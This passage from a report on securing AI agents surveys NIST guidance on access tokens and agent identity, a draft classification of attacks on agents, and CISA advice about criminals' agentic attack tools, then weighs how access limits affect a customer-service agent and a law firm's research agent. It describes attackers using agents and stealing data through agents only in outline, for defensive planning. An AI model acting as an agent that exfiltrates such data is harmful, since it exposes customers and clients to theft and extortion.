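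NIST has final guidance on protecting access tokens but not yet on identifying AI agents. The token guidelines (NIST, 2026), finalized in September, cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, and are meant for government agencies and cloud providers, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked for comments on how existing identity standards might apply to agents. It received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), but in November the project to demonstrate working systems was still only planned. NIST has meanwhile begun a series of blog posts on agent identity, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,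 2026).

In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, which is open for comment until 18 December. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), also published in November, covers criminals' own agents. CISA has responded to many incidents in which attackers used such tools against American government bodies and critical infrastructure. It found that the tools make attacks faster and more numerous but rely on the same weaknesses as before, so it recommends familiar measures, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, updating promptly and granting minimal permissions. The first two would probably have stopped JADEPUFFER from entering through an outdated Langflow server.

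The official advice is consistent and is based mostly on long experience with other software. But the six agencies offer no measurements of whether organizations that follow it lose less data, and they acknowledge that security tests for agents are still immature. None of the guidance covers whether a victim should pay.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

The six agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. Larkfield's agent does not meet this standard because it reads home addresses and sends money. An agent that met it could still do tasks such as explaining how to assemble a bookcase, but Larkfield's website can already do that. Companies that find this advice too strict may ignore the agencies' other advice as well. The agencies' suggestion to start with little access and extend it gradually is easier to follow.

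Larkfield would hardly notice most of the limits. Its agent works on one customer at a time, so a daily cap on lookups would matter only on an unusually busy day. Few refunds need to go to a different account. Setting up the limits is the larger burden. It can take days for each agent, judging by Baron's survey. Small companies may need vendors to make these limits the default.

An agent at a law firm is harder to restrict, because it is useful largely for searching everything the firm has written. Limiting it to a few hundred documents a day could make it worthless for research, while unlimited access would let a thief copy the kind of files that have brought the largest known payments for silence. The firm could require a separate access token for each client's files and let the agent hold only one at a time. Lawyers could no longer search across clients, but a thief with one token could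 threaten to publish only one client's secrets.
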